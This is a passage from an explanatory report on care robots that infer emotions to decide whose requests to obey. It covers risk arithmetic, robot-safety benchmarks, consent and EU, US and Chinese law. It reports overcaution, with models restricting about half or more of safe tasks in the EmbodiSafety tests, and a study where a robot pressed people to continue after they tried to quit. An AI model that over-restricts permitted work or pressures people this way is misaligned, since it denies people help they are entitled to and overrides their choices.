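| Asks a question | 5 | 10 |
| Refuses | 20 | 0 |

Asking someone with bad intentions a question causes some harm because that person may insist and get through. These numbers reflect a preference about which mistakes to avoid, and an operator could choose different numbers.

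If p is the probability that the request is ill-meant, the average harm is 100p from opening, 5(1 − p) + 10p from asking and 20(1 − p) from refusing. Opening does the least harm when p is below 1 in 19, or about 5%. Refusing does the least harm only when p is above 60%, and asking does the least in between. A robot that can ask therefore needs much stronger evidence to refuse someone than it did under the earlier threshold of one in six.

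An alarm from the 80% detector raises p only to 2%, which on these figures doesn't justify even a question. The totals for the same 1,000 requests as before show how much depends on the kind of question:

| Response to each alarm | Total harm |
|---|---|
| Refuse | 4,080 |
| Ask a question that costs an honest person 5 units | 1,135 |
| Ignore the alarm and open | 500 |
| Ask a question that costs an honest person 1 unit | 339 |

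Asking is better than ignoring the alarm only if each question burdens an honest person by less than about 1.8 units. "Shall I read out the dose?" might fall below that limit, but "Why do you want these at this hour?" probably wouldn't. In an emergency even a polite question takes time, so the robot should hand over the tablets first and offer to call a doctor while the daughter is giving them to her father.

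The same reasoning applies to the daughter under threat. Suppose that one request in 2,000 comes from someone acting under threat, and that 90% of people under threat look frightened, compared with 10% of everyone else. Then only about one frightened person in 220 is under threat. A robot that responded to every frightened face would reach 90% of the people under threat, along with many more who weren't. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the robot offers help, but not if it sends the police.

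In Kuzmenko and Shvai's simulation, the robot's ability to ask mattered at least as much as its ability to see feelings. Harm from obeying risky commands rose from 1.7% to 5.0% when the robot could no longer ask for clarification or suggest an alternative, and to 3.1% when the researchers hid the person's feelings. In the harder tests, the two changes were about equally harmful.

Suggesting an alternative also makes a refusal easier to accept. Kuzmenko and Shvai had 54 people, mostly young adults in Ukraine, rate a robot's responses to risky requests, such as lifting a crate too heavy for it. On a scale from 1 to 7, their trust averaged 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it refused sympathetically and 6.20 when it refused but offered something safer. Every request was clearly dangerous, so the ratings don't show how an honest person would feel about a robot that refused a reasonable request.

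Physical restraint is the most extreme restrictive use. Wagner and Briscoe say a robot carer may face situations that include restraining a patient to prevent self-harm. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a review, quotes the researchers Sharkey and Sharkey, who were happy for a robot to notice an overflowing bath or a cooker left on but feared that restraining people for their own good could lead to "authoritarian robotics". A robot can turn off a tap by mistake without hurting anyone, but holding a frightened person by the arm may injure them even if the robot is right about the danger.

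### When concern is unwelcome

Even offering help can do harm if a robot does it too often, such as at every sign of confusion. In *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026), carers said that when they noticed a person with dementia was disoriented, they often chose not to correct them, for instance because the confusion would soon come back. One participant said a robot should know whether the person "likes being told or asked".

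Once a person says "okay", the robot dog's program ignores the same continuous sign until it has stopped, so someone resting on a sofa gets one question instead of one a minute. A robot that read emotions could benefit from the same rule. If the daughter said she was fine, it would stop treating her trembling hands as new evidence, and its suspicion couldn't build up as it did in the feedback loop described earlier. But "okay" may be false. A proud man may say it with a broken hip, and the man in the hallway could say it himself, since the system Meng and colleagues describe has no step for checking who is speaking.

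A question can also feel like an accusation, especially if the robot asks only some people. The second carer in the earlier example would soon notice that the robot questioned her three times as often as her colleague. Pharmacists avoid this problem by asking everyone for a name and date of birth. Similarly, a robot could read out the dose to every visitor, without needing to assess anyone's emotions. Nobody would feel singled out, and the robot would catch the wrong box whether the calm nurse or the flustered daughter had brought it.

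People may also give a robot's suggestions more weight than its designers intend. Wagner and Briscoe describe a study in which 87% of older adults complied when a robot prompted them to eat, and another in which two-thirds of participants poured orange juice over a plant because a robot asked them to. Someone this compliant could take "You seem upset, perhaps you should sit down" as an order. Wagner and Briscoe warn that a robot's knowledge of a person's psychology could be used to manipulate or coerce that person.

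Dependence is harder to measure. Meng and colleagues cite research showing that people can form lasting attachments to animal-like robots, and suggest that a safety check may be more acceptable from a familiar companion than from a monitoring device. But an old man whose robot usually notices when he is unwell might stop telling his daughter about his pain, and then nobody would know if the robot missed it one day. This is a guess about long-term use, and short trials can't test it.

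### Checks that don't depend on feelings

A robot reads emotions to estimate p, the probability of misuse, in the earlier formula R = L × p, but it can often do more by reducing the loss, L. Suppose it hands over one prescribed dose instead of unlocking the whole cabinet, which cuts the harm from misuse from 100 units to 10. If a wrongful refusal still does 20 units of harm, handing over the dose does less harm on average than refusing unless p is above two-thirds, so the robot can serve almost anyone without knowing how they feel.

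A limit on the dose is one of four kinds of check that could replace an emotion reading. Each works for some problems and fails for others:

| What is wrong | Identity and permissions | Limits on the request | A second person | Past reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger is posing as the daughter | usually detects it | reduce the loss | likely to detect it | no record to go by |
| The daughter has the wrong box | no help | detect it if the robot has the prescription | likely to detect it | little help |
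| The father has forgotten his last dose | no help | detect it if the robot logs each dose | may detect it | little help |
| Someone is threatening the daughter | no help | reduce the loss | may detect it if the robot can ask out of earshot | no help |

To check permissions, the robot has to confirm that the person is the daughter, using a code, a phone or her face, and then look up whether she may open the cabinet. Derner's program counts any order from an unauthorised person as unsafe, and it carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in its tests. But those tests used written descriptions of the scene, so the program didn't have to recognise anyone, whereas a robot in a dark flat would.

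Strict permissions can also be dangerous. A neighbour who finds the old man gasping for breath can't get his inhaler without an access code. Hospitals deal with this through "break-glass" access, which lets staff override the rules in an emergency but requires them to justify it later. Similarly, a care robot could release an inhaler to anyone who declared an emergency, whether or not they seemed panicked. It could also call an ambulance and tell the family.

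A robot that relies on permissions can help the daughter under threat if she can signal for help herself. Some burglar alarms accept a second code that appears to switch the alarm off but silently calls for help. With such a code, the robot wouldn't have to guess from her face whether she was in danger, but she would have to set it up beforehand and remember it while terrified.

The robot could ask a second person, such as the father or an on-call nurse, who knows things it doesn't. But this takes time, and the father may be unconscious or may be the one who is confused. If the robot rang the nurse about every alarm from the 80% detector, she would get about two needless calls a day from one household and might start approving requests without listening. The robot could also use a record of a person's past reliability, like the one Pepper kept in the sticker game designed by Vinanzi and colleagues.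 But it would have no record for a stranger, and a record can't show that a reliable person is in trouble tonight.

### Do robot safety tests consider the user's state?

Since 2025, researchers have published several benchmarks, or standard sets of test cases, that measure whether AI models can judge if a robot's next action is physically safe. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced one of the best known, Google DeepMind's ASIMOV.

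*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, which includes test cases based on injury reports from American emergency departments. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to identify the most likely injury, rate its severity and predict whether a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother, would reduce the risk.

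The leading models of September 2025 identified the type of injury in 92.3% of written cases on average. They were worse at predicting what an action would do, with a top score of 74%. They were also worse at recognising risks in video than in text, with accuracy falling by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. A robot has to work from live images, often with a smaller, faster model, and those models usually did even worse. Newer models may have closed some of these gaps.

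The child's age and the pill in his mouth matter in that example, but his feelings don't. *GuardianBench* (2026) also leaves out the user. It pairs the same household scene with a safe instruction and an unsafe one, so a model can't succeed by treating every scene with a knife in it as dangerous. This is a good test of whether a model understands the request itself. A model that does well on it should catch an order to put something flammable on a hot stove, whether the person giving it is furious or cheerful.

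*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,632 tasks in which they can obey, refuse, ask for missing information, go ahead with precautions, recover from a failure or hand over to a human. To score, a model has to choose the right response, identify the danger and propose a workable next step. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, did all three in 56.1% of the tasks based on a single image and 61.5% of those based on a sequence of images.

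Claude Opus 5.5 never agreed to a harmful goal in these tests, but it put unnecessary restrictions on 49.2% of the single-image tasks that were safe to carry out as requested. So a robot can often restrict safe tasks even when it ignores feelings and judges only the request and the scene. Cui and colleagues gave two small models extra training on safety examples. Both became much more accurate overall, but in the image sequences they each restricted 71.9% of the tasks that were safe to continue.

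In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced the newest version of ASIMOV, which tests models that direct a robot's movements. Google DeepMind's *Evals* page lists four abilities: refusing tasks that break operating limits, stopping for hardware faults or people who come too close, blocking tasks the robot is unlikely to manage, and asking a human about unclear instructions. None of them involves the user's emotional state. The relevant information about a person is mainly their location. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model stopped a humanoid when someone was nearby and let it resume once the area was clear. Even for this judgement, which is much simpler than judging emotions, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated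 system".

Some chatbot research does take the user's state into account. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) tests whether models recognise that a question can be dangerous for one person and harmless for others. For example, a question about how long a person can go without eating is riskier when the person asking has an eating disorder. The model receives this information in a written profile, so it doesn't have to infer it. A care robot could use a medical record in the same way, by refusing to hand a week's supply of tablets to someone with a history of overdose. The patient or a doctor could read that record and correct it.

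*PSG-Agent* (2025) goes further and infers a user's emotional state from the chat. It adds this to a profile, which a second program uses to decide whether a request is safe. The instructions to the second program say that "small changes in user profile can flip outcomes". That makes sense if the profile is right, since a request for sleeping pills means something different when it comes from a person in despair. But if a robot built its profile from a face and a voice, a passing shadow or breathlessness from climbing stairs could change the profile enough to flip the decision.

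## What does the law allow?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans some uses of software that reads emotions, classes the rest as high-risk and requires operators to tell people when such a system is reading their emotions. The Act has no specific rule for robots that decide whom to trust, so its effect depends on what the robot infers, where it works and who runs it. The Act puts duties on both the provider, which is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which is the person or organisation that uses it.

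### What counts as emotion recognition

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from people's biometric data, which can come from the face, voice, gait or heart rate. Because the definition includes intentions, it would also cover a robot that inferred "likely to steal" directly from the daughter's shaking hands, without first labelling her "agitated".

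The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give a similar example, in which police body cameras flag an "aggressive posture" to assess whether someone is likely to fight. Under the draft's broad reading of "emotions or intentions", a company can't avoid the rules by saying its product detects an angry attitude instead of anger. The draft also criticises the technology for limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which are the weaknesses Barrett and colleagues tested for in research on faces.

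The definition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. A camera that detects a drowsy driver is therefore not an emotion recognition system, and neither is software that detects illness. The definition probably also excludes the robot dog that looks for falls and closed eyes.

Detecting an obvious expression or movement doesn't count as emotion recognition either, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion or intention. A robot may note that the daughter has raised her voice, but it is recognising emotion once it concludes from her voice that she is angry.

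The Act's examples of emotions and physical states include neither stress nor confusion, so it is unclear whether they count. The direction-asking robot measured whether people sounded unsure of the way, and it is debatable whether that is an emotion. Pepper's record of who gave it good advice clearly falls outside the definition, because Pepper did not infer emotions or intentions from biometric data.

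### The ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the ban mentions only emotions, although the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system also includes inferring intentions. An employer might therefore argue that a robot that predicts theft is lawful because it infers only workers' intentions.

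The Commission rejects that reading. Its guidelines confirm that the ban also covers inferred intentions, according to the law firm Freshfields. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

The ban is meant to protect people who have less power than their employer or school. It also covers recruitment and probation, as HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* explains. It doesn't protect customers in the same way. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a call centre breaks the ban if it tracks its employees' anger, but not if it tracks its customers' anger. The guidelines also allow a supermarket to use cameras to detect customers who seem about to commit a robbery, if it doesn't track employees and has sufficient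 safeguards. That use, which the workplace ban does not prevent, is close to a robot judging a stranger at a medicine cabinet.

The guidelines interpret the safety exception narrowly, as covering the protection of life and health but not the protection of property against theft or fraud. A care home where drugs were going missing therefore couldn't rely on it to read nurses' emotions. The home might argue that the theft threatens health because stolen or misused drugs can kill a resident. But it would then have to explain why it needed to read nurses' emotions when it could limit each release to one prescribed dose, and the poor accuracy of emotion-based lie detection would weaken its case.

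### When a trust score becomes a social score

The Act also bans social scoring by public and private bodies. A system falls under this ban if it evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics, and the score leads to at least one of two kinds of unfavourable treatment:

- treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from
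- treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

A score of 0.4 that the robot calculates once and then deletes probably isn't social scoring, because it doesn't evaluate the daughter over time. A robot that keeps a low trust score from one visit to the next comes closer, but whether the ban applied would still depend on how the robot treated her. If Pepper stopped following advice from someone who had repeatedly given it false tips, the context would be the same and the response proportionate. If a care home used the robot's record of a nurse's agitation to decide whether she could rent a staff flat, the context would be unrelated. If a robot withheld urgent medicine because the daughter's voice had trembled the week before, the treatment would be grossly disproportionate to anything she had done.

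The two bans cover different problems, because the workplace ban can apply to a single emotion reading and the social-scoring ban can apply to a score that doesn't involve emotion.

### What applies in December 2026

Every emotion recognition system that the EU's AI Act doesn't ban is high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Deployers have duties too, such as monitoring how the system works.

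These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on social scoring and on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating | 2 August 2026 |
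| High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Some robots may avoid the high-risk duties for longer. If a company lawfully sells or puts into service one unit of a model in the EU before the duties start to apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A company that launched an emotion-reading robot in November 2027 could therefore still sell it under the old rules in 2030. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

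The Omnibus also moved machinery into a part of the Act where most of the Act's duties don't apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. This change affects AI that keeps a robot's movements safe. Emotion recognition is high-risk under a separate list, so building it into a machine doesn't appear to delay the duties that apply to it beyond December 2027.

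Until then, the main AI Act duty specific to emotion recognition outside work and education is to tell everyone exposed to the system, including children, that it is in use. The deployer must do this by the time exposure begins. The notice can be text, speech or an icon, and people with disabilities must be able to understand it. The Commission's examples include a pop-up before a computer game that records players' faces to capture their emotions.

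The notice doesn't have to include the reason the robot reads people's emotions. A sign with the words "This robot recognises emotions" would meet the duty even if the robot used those emotions to decide whose requests to refuse. A visitor who saw the sign would probably assume that the robot used them to treat people kindly.

National authorities will do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Informing people about a banned or otherwise unlawful system doesn't make it legal.

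### One robot in three places

Suppose the same robot works in a warehouse, a care home and the old man's flat. In each place, it estimates people's emotions to decide whether to follow their instructions.

| Whom the robot reads | Does the workplace ban apply? | Who must tell the person? | Who has high-risk duties from December 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warehouse worker | yes | notice can't make it lawful | not applicable, because the use is banned |
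| A nurse in a care home | yes, unless a narrow exception applies | notice can't make it lawful | not applicable, if the use is banned |
| A resident or visiting relative in a care home | probably not | the care home | the maker and the care home |
| A paid carer in a flat, where her agency runs the robot | probably | notice can't make it lawful | not applicable, if the use is banned |
| A paid carer in a flat, where the old man runs the robot | probably not against him | nobody, under the AI Act | the maker, but not the old man |

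The law doesn't allow a warehouse robot to ignore a supervisor's order because he sounds angry. The robot could stop whenever someone shouted, because it would be reacting to a raised voice without inferring an emotion. It could also check whether the supervisor had permission to give the order, or detect that a forklift driver was falling asleep.

The care home is harder because staff and residents share the same rooms. The robot may be allowed to read a frightened resident but not the nurse beside her. It could tell them apart by recognising everyone's face, but that would mean collecting more sensitive data. A simpler option would be to keep emotion recognition off by default and turn it on only for particular residents in their own rooms, when no staff were present.

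The home would also have to inform visitors before the robot reads their emotions. Telling the daughter at her father's door is too late if the robot has already read hers in the corridor. A sign at the entrance might be enough for her, but a resident with dementia might need a spoken explanation, perhaps more than once.

The law protects people least in the old man's flat. The AI Act's duties for deployers don't apply to a private individual using a system for a purely personal, non-professional activity. If he buys the robot to help him at home, he doesn't have to tell the visiting carer that it reads her emotions. Yet the flat is her workplace, and his robot could question her every morning in a way the law wouldn't allow her employer's robot to.

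The exclusion doesn't cover the maker, which still has to design the robot so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The maker will also have to meet the high-risk duties when they apply. But the maker may not know who visits the flat, and it doesn't have to tell the carer about emotion recognition under the duty to inform, which falls on deployers.

The position changes if the carer's agency chooses to use the robot and decides how. The European Commission treats whoever is responsible for those decisions as the deployer, even if somebody else has technical control. The agency would then be using an emotion recognition system on its own worker. If the old man employs the carer directly, it is less clear whether his use is still purely personal. He earns nothing from the robot, which supports applying the exclusion, but he is also acting as an employer, and a court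 might decide that this matters more.

### What data protection law adds

A system that the AI Act allows can still be unlawful under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR applies to information about an identifiable person. An organisation must have a legal basis for using this information, collect no more than it needs, and explain why it is collecting it. A care home would therefore have to disclose that emotion readings affected whom the robot obeyed, even though the notice required by the AI Act can leave this out.

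The AI Act and the GDPR define biometric data differently. The AI Act doesn't require the data to identify anyone. The GDPR requires it to allow or confirm a person's identification, and specially protects it only when someone uses it to identify a person. A robot that estimates fear from a face without recognising whose face it is may therefore be recognising emotion under the AI Act without using specially protected biometric data under the GDPR.

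Health data has special protection whether or not the robot uses it to identify someone. A pulse reading may reveal a heart condition, and a record that someone seems anxious every day may reveal something about her mental health. The medicine cabinet's log could be sensitive too. In the *Lindenapotheke* case in 2024, the Court of Justice held that details customers enter when ordering pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even when the medicines don't need a prescription.

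An organisation generally can't use health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the provision of health care. The health-care exception might cover a resident's pulse, but it would be much harder to apply to a visiting daughter's. One problem with consent is that someone who depends on the robot may not be free to refuse.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone urgent medicine would surely count as significant, but refusing to fetch a glass of water usually wouldn't. In the *SCHUFA* case in 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, the restriction might still apply if a care home had a nurse approve every refusal but she always followed the robot's score.

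The GDPR doesn't apply to a private person's purely personal or household activities, so it may leave the same gap in the flat as the AI Act does. But in *Ryneš* (2014), the Court of Justice ruled that this exemption didn't cover a man's home security camera, because it also filmed a public street. A robot that watched the pavement or a shared stairwell could fall outside the exemption too. The ruling doesn't settle whether the exemption covers a robot that records a paid carer inside the flat.

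The exemption also protects only the householder. If the robot sends recordings to its maker's servers and the maker uses them to improve its software, the maker has to comply with the GDPR, and the carer could ask the maker for a copy of her data. A robot that processed everything locally and deleted it would be better for her privacy in most ways, but it could leave her with nobody to ask about her data.

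### The United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act, so the rules depend on the state and the setting. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, requires private organisations to give written notice and get a written release before collecting a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without proving that it caused them further harm. Under a 2024 amendment, a person can recover damages only once if an organisation repeatedly collects their data by the same method.

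The Illinois law regulates how organisations collect data, not what they infer from it. An employer with valid releases could still use facial scans to estimate emotions. A robot that detected shaking hands or a fast pulse might not collect any of the data the law lists. Courts have disagreed about how well a face scan must be able to identify someone for the law to cover it. The law also excludes some information collected in health care.

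Unlike the EU's laws, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act has no general exemption for households. It counts individuals as private entities, so an old man in Chicago whose robot scanned his carer's face might need her written release. The EU's AI Act would not impose that duty on a man in Berlin.

Since August 2025, Illinois has barred licensed professionals from letting AI detect clients' emotions or mental states as part of therapy. That law wouldn't stop a home robot from reading a visitor's emotions. In California, privacy regulations that took effect in January 2026 require businesses covered by the state's privacy law to assess the risks before using personal information to train emotion recognition systems, but don't ban the systems.

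An older federal law, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, may be more relevant to trust scores. It bars most private employers from using lie detectors on workers and job applicants. Its definition of a lie detector includes voice stress analysers and similar devices used to give an opinion about someone's honesty. If a warehouse robot measured a worker's voice to decide whether he was lying, a court might well consider the robot a lie detector. The law would be harder to apply if the robot decided only that he was upset.

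In 2024, a federal judge in Massachusetts let a job applicant pursue a claim that an AI-analysed video interview was an illegal lie detector under state law. The judge didn't decide whether the interview was a lie detector, but the case suggests that a company could face legal trouble for claiming to measure integrity, even if its software only analyses expressions.

### China

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures for services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally, which could include companion robots. The adopted measures may differ, so the draft is evidence of the regulator's approach but not a guide to companies' current duties.

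The draft would require providers to be able to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, while protecting their privacy. If a user showed extreme emotions or signs of addiction, the provider would have to intervene. If a user clearly threatened suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The EU focuses on the risks of reading emotions, whereas the draft also treats failing to notice them as a risk.

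The draft would also protect older people. Providers would have to help them set up emergency contacts and couldn't offer them a service that imitated a relative. These rules would support a robot that called the daughter because her father was in despair, but not one that distrusted her because she sounded upset when she arrived.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, applies more broadly. It treats biometric and health information as sensitive, and an organisation that relies on consent to use such information must obtain that consent separately. But the law exempts individuals who handle information for personal or family affairs, so a carer visiting a private flat in Shanghai could be left unprotected, much like one in Berlin.

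## What would count as consent to being read?

Where the law leaves a gap, as it does for the carer in a private flat, people can still decide among themselves whether a robot may read their emotions. Consent usually has to be informed, specific and free, and people have to be able to withdraw it. Doctors and researchers try to meet these conditions for one operation or one study at a time, but a care robot senses all day, in rooms that other people walk through.

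### Informed, specific and revocable

Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, apply legal ideas about informed consent to social robots, mainly from a Canadian perspective. They stress that people can receive information without understanding it. A patient may agree to a "tissue removal", for example, without realising that the surgeon will take out a whole organ. A sign that mentions emotion recognition but not trust scores can mislead a visitor in the same way.

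A robot's body can also mislead people. A robot that closes its eyes may still be watching through a camera elsewhere. Berzuk and colleagues discuss the philosopher Danaher's view that hiding an ability is a robot's worst kind of deception, because it leads people to lower their guard. The daughter might hold back her tears until the robot turned its head away, but a camera in its chest could still record them.

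Sometimes the maker can't fully inform people either. The designers of the direction-asking robot could have told passers-by that hesitating halves the score for that part of their answer. But when a language model makes the decision, the maker may not know how much trembling hands affect it.

Consent also has to be specific to a use. A man who lets the robot notice when he is sad so that it can play him music has not agreed to have his word doubted whenever he is sad. The camera and software may be the same for both uses, but he can refuse the music, whereas he could be denied his medicine if the robot doubts him. The robot should therefore ask about each use separately instead of relying on a single setting called "emotion features".

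Roemmich and Andalibi found in *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare* that people care about the purpose of a reading. They surveyed a representative sample of 300 US adults and another 385 people who belonged to minority genders, were people of colour or had a mental illness. Participants judged 56 scenarios in which an employer or health-care provider inferred emotions for one of 14 purposes. In every scenario, the person had consented and the information would stay confidential, but the judgements were still generally unfavourable. Participants were more positive about employers inferring emotions to promote safety than to diagnose medical conditions. The group of 385 had stronger privacy concerns overall but were more positive about purposes that could improve their access to care.

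Withdrawing consent should also cover past readings. If the daughter withdraws after several readings have raised the robot's estimate of ill intent to 45%, the robot has to delete that estimate as well as stop reading her. Researchers often offer study participants a similar option. For *Is it always watching?* (2025), Bell, Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 19 Americans about a home robot that they presented as a real company's product, then explained the deception and let participants withdraw their data.

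People may find it hard to withdraw consent by telling the robot to stop. Berzuk and colleagues describe an experiment in which people doing dull tasks knew that they could quit at any time. When they tried to, a robot urged them to continue, and nearly half obeyed. A physical switch would let people withdraw without having to argue with the robot.

Consent can also go out of date. HRI Value Compass' *Privacy*, a guide to values in human-robot interaction, describes consent as spread over time and across users, bystanders and institutions. If the daughter agreed to a robot that offered comfort, and an update later added trust scores, the robot would need to ask her again.

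### Refusing without a penalty

Consent is free only if a person can refuse without being punished for it. That is especially difficult when a robot uses emotions to decide whom to trust, because refusing can look suspicious. Suppose 40% of ill-meaning visitors and 10% of well-meaning ones decline to be read. By Bayes' rule, a refusal then multiplies the odds of ill intent by 4. An alarm from the 80% detector does the same, so the robot would distrust the daughter as much for refusing as it would if the detector had flagged her as lying.

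People may agree to be read only because refusing looks bad. Imagine ten visitors who would get trust scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0 if the robot read them. Anyone who declines gets the average score of everyone who declines. If all ten decline, each gets 0.55, so the five who would score 0.6 or more do better by agreeing. The average for the rest then drops to 0.3, which gives the visitors at 0.4 and 0.5 a reason to agree too. This continues until only the visitor at 0.1 has nothing to gain by agreeing. Economists call this unravelling. It is particularly unfair to someone whose stutter or stiff face the software misreads, because that person gets a low score whether they agree or decline.

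The robot could instead draw no conclusion from a refusal and give anyone who declines a standard score of, say, 0.6. But if a calm reading earns 0.8 and an agitated one 0.4, a calm visitor loses 0.2 by protecting her privacy. An agitated visitor gains 0.2 by declining, so a nervous thief would decline too. As long as the readings affect what people can get from the robot, some of them will be worse off for refusing.

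The robot can avoid this by using readings only to make offers that people can turn down. Everyone at the medicine cabinet would go through the same checks on permission and dose. If the daughter had agreed to be read and seemed frightened, the robot could offer to call a nurse. If she refused to be read, she would lose only that offer. The robot would also have to keep her refusal out of any record that affects how people treat her.

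A robot that worked this way would no longer be using emotions to decide whom to trust. So it seems that people can't freely consent to emotion-based trust scores when a robot controls something they need.

### Could a robot presume consent?

People don't ask permission for everything they do to one another. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019) discusses a robot waiter deciding when to take a diner's plate, and asks whether it should presume consent if the diner would have agreed given time to answer. Presuming consent may be reasonable for an act that almost everyone accepts, but surveys suggest that emotion recognition is less widely accepted.

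Researchers at the University of Michigan School of Information asked nearly 600 people in the United States about emotion recognition in 11 contexts, including cars, children's toys and job interviews. According to the school's *Feeling unheard* (2025), comfort was low in all of them, including health care, where it was highest. People were somewhat more comfortable with software detecting happiness or surprise. People with disabilities were less comfortable than others, while people of colour were generally more comfortable than white people, except in contexts such as public spaces and job interviews.

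People may also find a method useful without being comfortable with it. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 participants rated six ways an AI system could adapt to them, including by using their bodily responses or psychological characteristics such as mood. Some found the use of psychological characteristics helpful but uncomfortable, so a robot's maker can't infer consent from evidence that people would benefit.

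These surveys measure people's attitudes to uses that are described to them. Berzuk and colleagues point out that people's actual decisions about their data often don't match their stated preferences. That is a reason not to use a survey to predict how many people would agree to a robot's request, and it means the robot has to ask them.

### The people in the flat

Suppose the father now has dementia, and his son, who lives elsewhere, bought the robot and set it up. The people the robot meets differ in whether they can agree to be read, and in who can agree for them.

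| Person | Who can agree? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The son, who owns the robot | he can, for himself | he may have to accept all the maker's terms or go without the robot |
| The father | he can, when he understands; otherwise someone with legal authority | his understanding varies |
| The paid carer | she can | she may fear losing work |
| The visiting daughter | she can | she may have no time to consider it |
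| A visiting child | a parent, with the child's agreement | the child may treat the robot as a friend |
| A neighbour at the door | she can, if anyone asks her | the robot may read her first |

The son can turn emotion recognition off for everyone, but owning the robot doesn't entitle him to consent for other adults. Makers may leave him to get the others' consent. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) examined major brands' privacy policies and found that those mentioning bystanders usually did so in disclaimers meant to make the device's owner responsible. The policies gave owners almost no practical help in meeting that responsibility.

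Dementia gradually takes away the father's ability to decide, and he may understand a simple question in the morning but not in the evening. While he can still follow an explanation, he could record his wishes for later. For example, he could let the robot look for fear or pain to offer help, but never to doubt him. The explanation should include who runs the robot and who sees the readings. *Privacy at Home* (2020) cites research in which knowing who was operating a robot mattered to people's privacy concerns.

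When the father can't follow the explanation, his legal representative has to decide, guided by what he would have wanted. His assent, or willingness at the time, still matters. Someone he knows could briefly ask him each day, at a time when he is usually alert, whether he is willing, and have him explain in his own words what the robot will look for. If he can't explain it but is willing, his representative's decision can stand for that day. If he says no, waves the robot away or hangs a towel over its camera, the robot should stop reading him.

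A robot shouldn't judge from a person's face whether they consent to being read. It would have to read their feelings to find out whether it was allowed to, and it could mistake a blank expression for agreement.

The carer understands the question but may not feel free to refuse, because the family could ask her agency to send someone else. For *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues surveyed 395 US adults about emotion recognition at work. UMSI reports that 51% raised concerns about privacy, 36% mentioned wrong readings that employers would take at face value, and 33% feared unjust employment decisions. For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 US workers, who saw the technology as a deep violation of their privacy. Care workers already have to seem cheerful on bad days, and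 the researchers warn that the technology may force workers to display the feelings their employer expects.

Neither study focused on home carers, but they face a similar imbalance of power. As with care-home staff, the safest arrangement is to turn emotion recognition off while the carer is in the flat. The father would lose the robot's readings during her visit, but she would be there to notice if he was frightened.

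The daughter can give or refuse consent, but not freely in the middle of the night while her father is in pain. If the robot asks for permission to read her emotions before it will open the cabinet, she will say yes to anything. It should ask during an ordinary visit and leave emotion recognition off until she agrees.

Participants interviewed by Bell and colleagues wanted the robot to ask permission every time it used a child's data. That would give parents control, but a parent who gets twenty requests in an afternoon may start approving them without reading them. Asking once per visit for each purpose might work better. A child's refusal should count even if a parent has agreed. Berzuk and colleagues cite evidence that children tell robots secrets they wouldn't tell an adult, so a child may not realise that the robot could pass them on.

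In *On manipulation by emotional AI*, adults in UK focus groups feared that toys responding to children's expressions could exploit the children's weaknesses. In a follow-up survey of 2,068 people, large majorities were concerned about manipulation through such toys.

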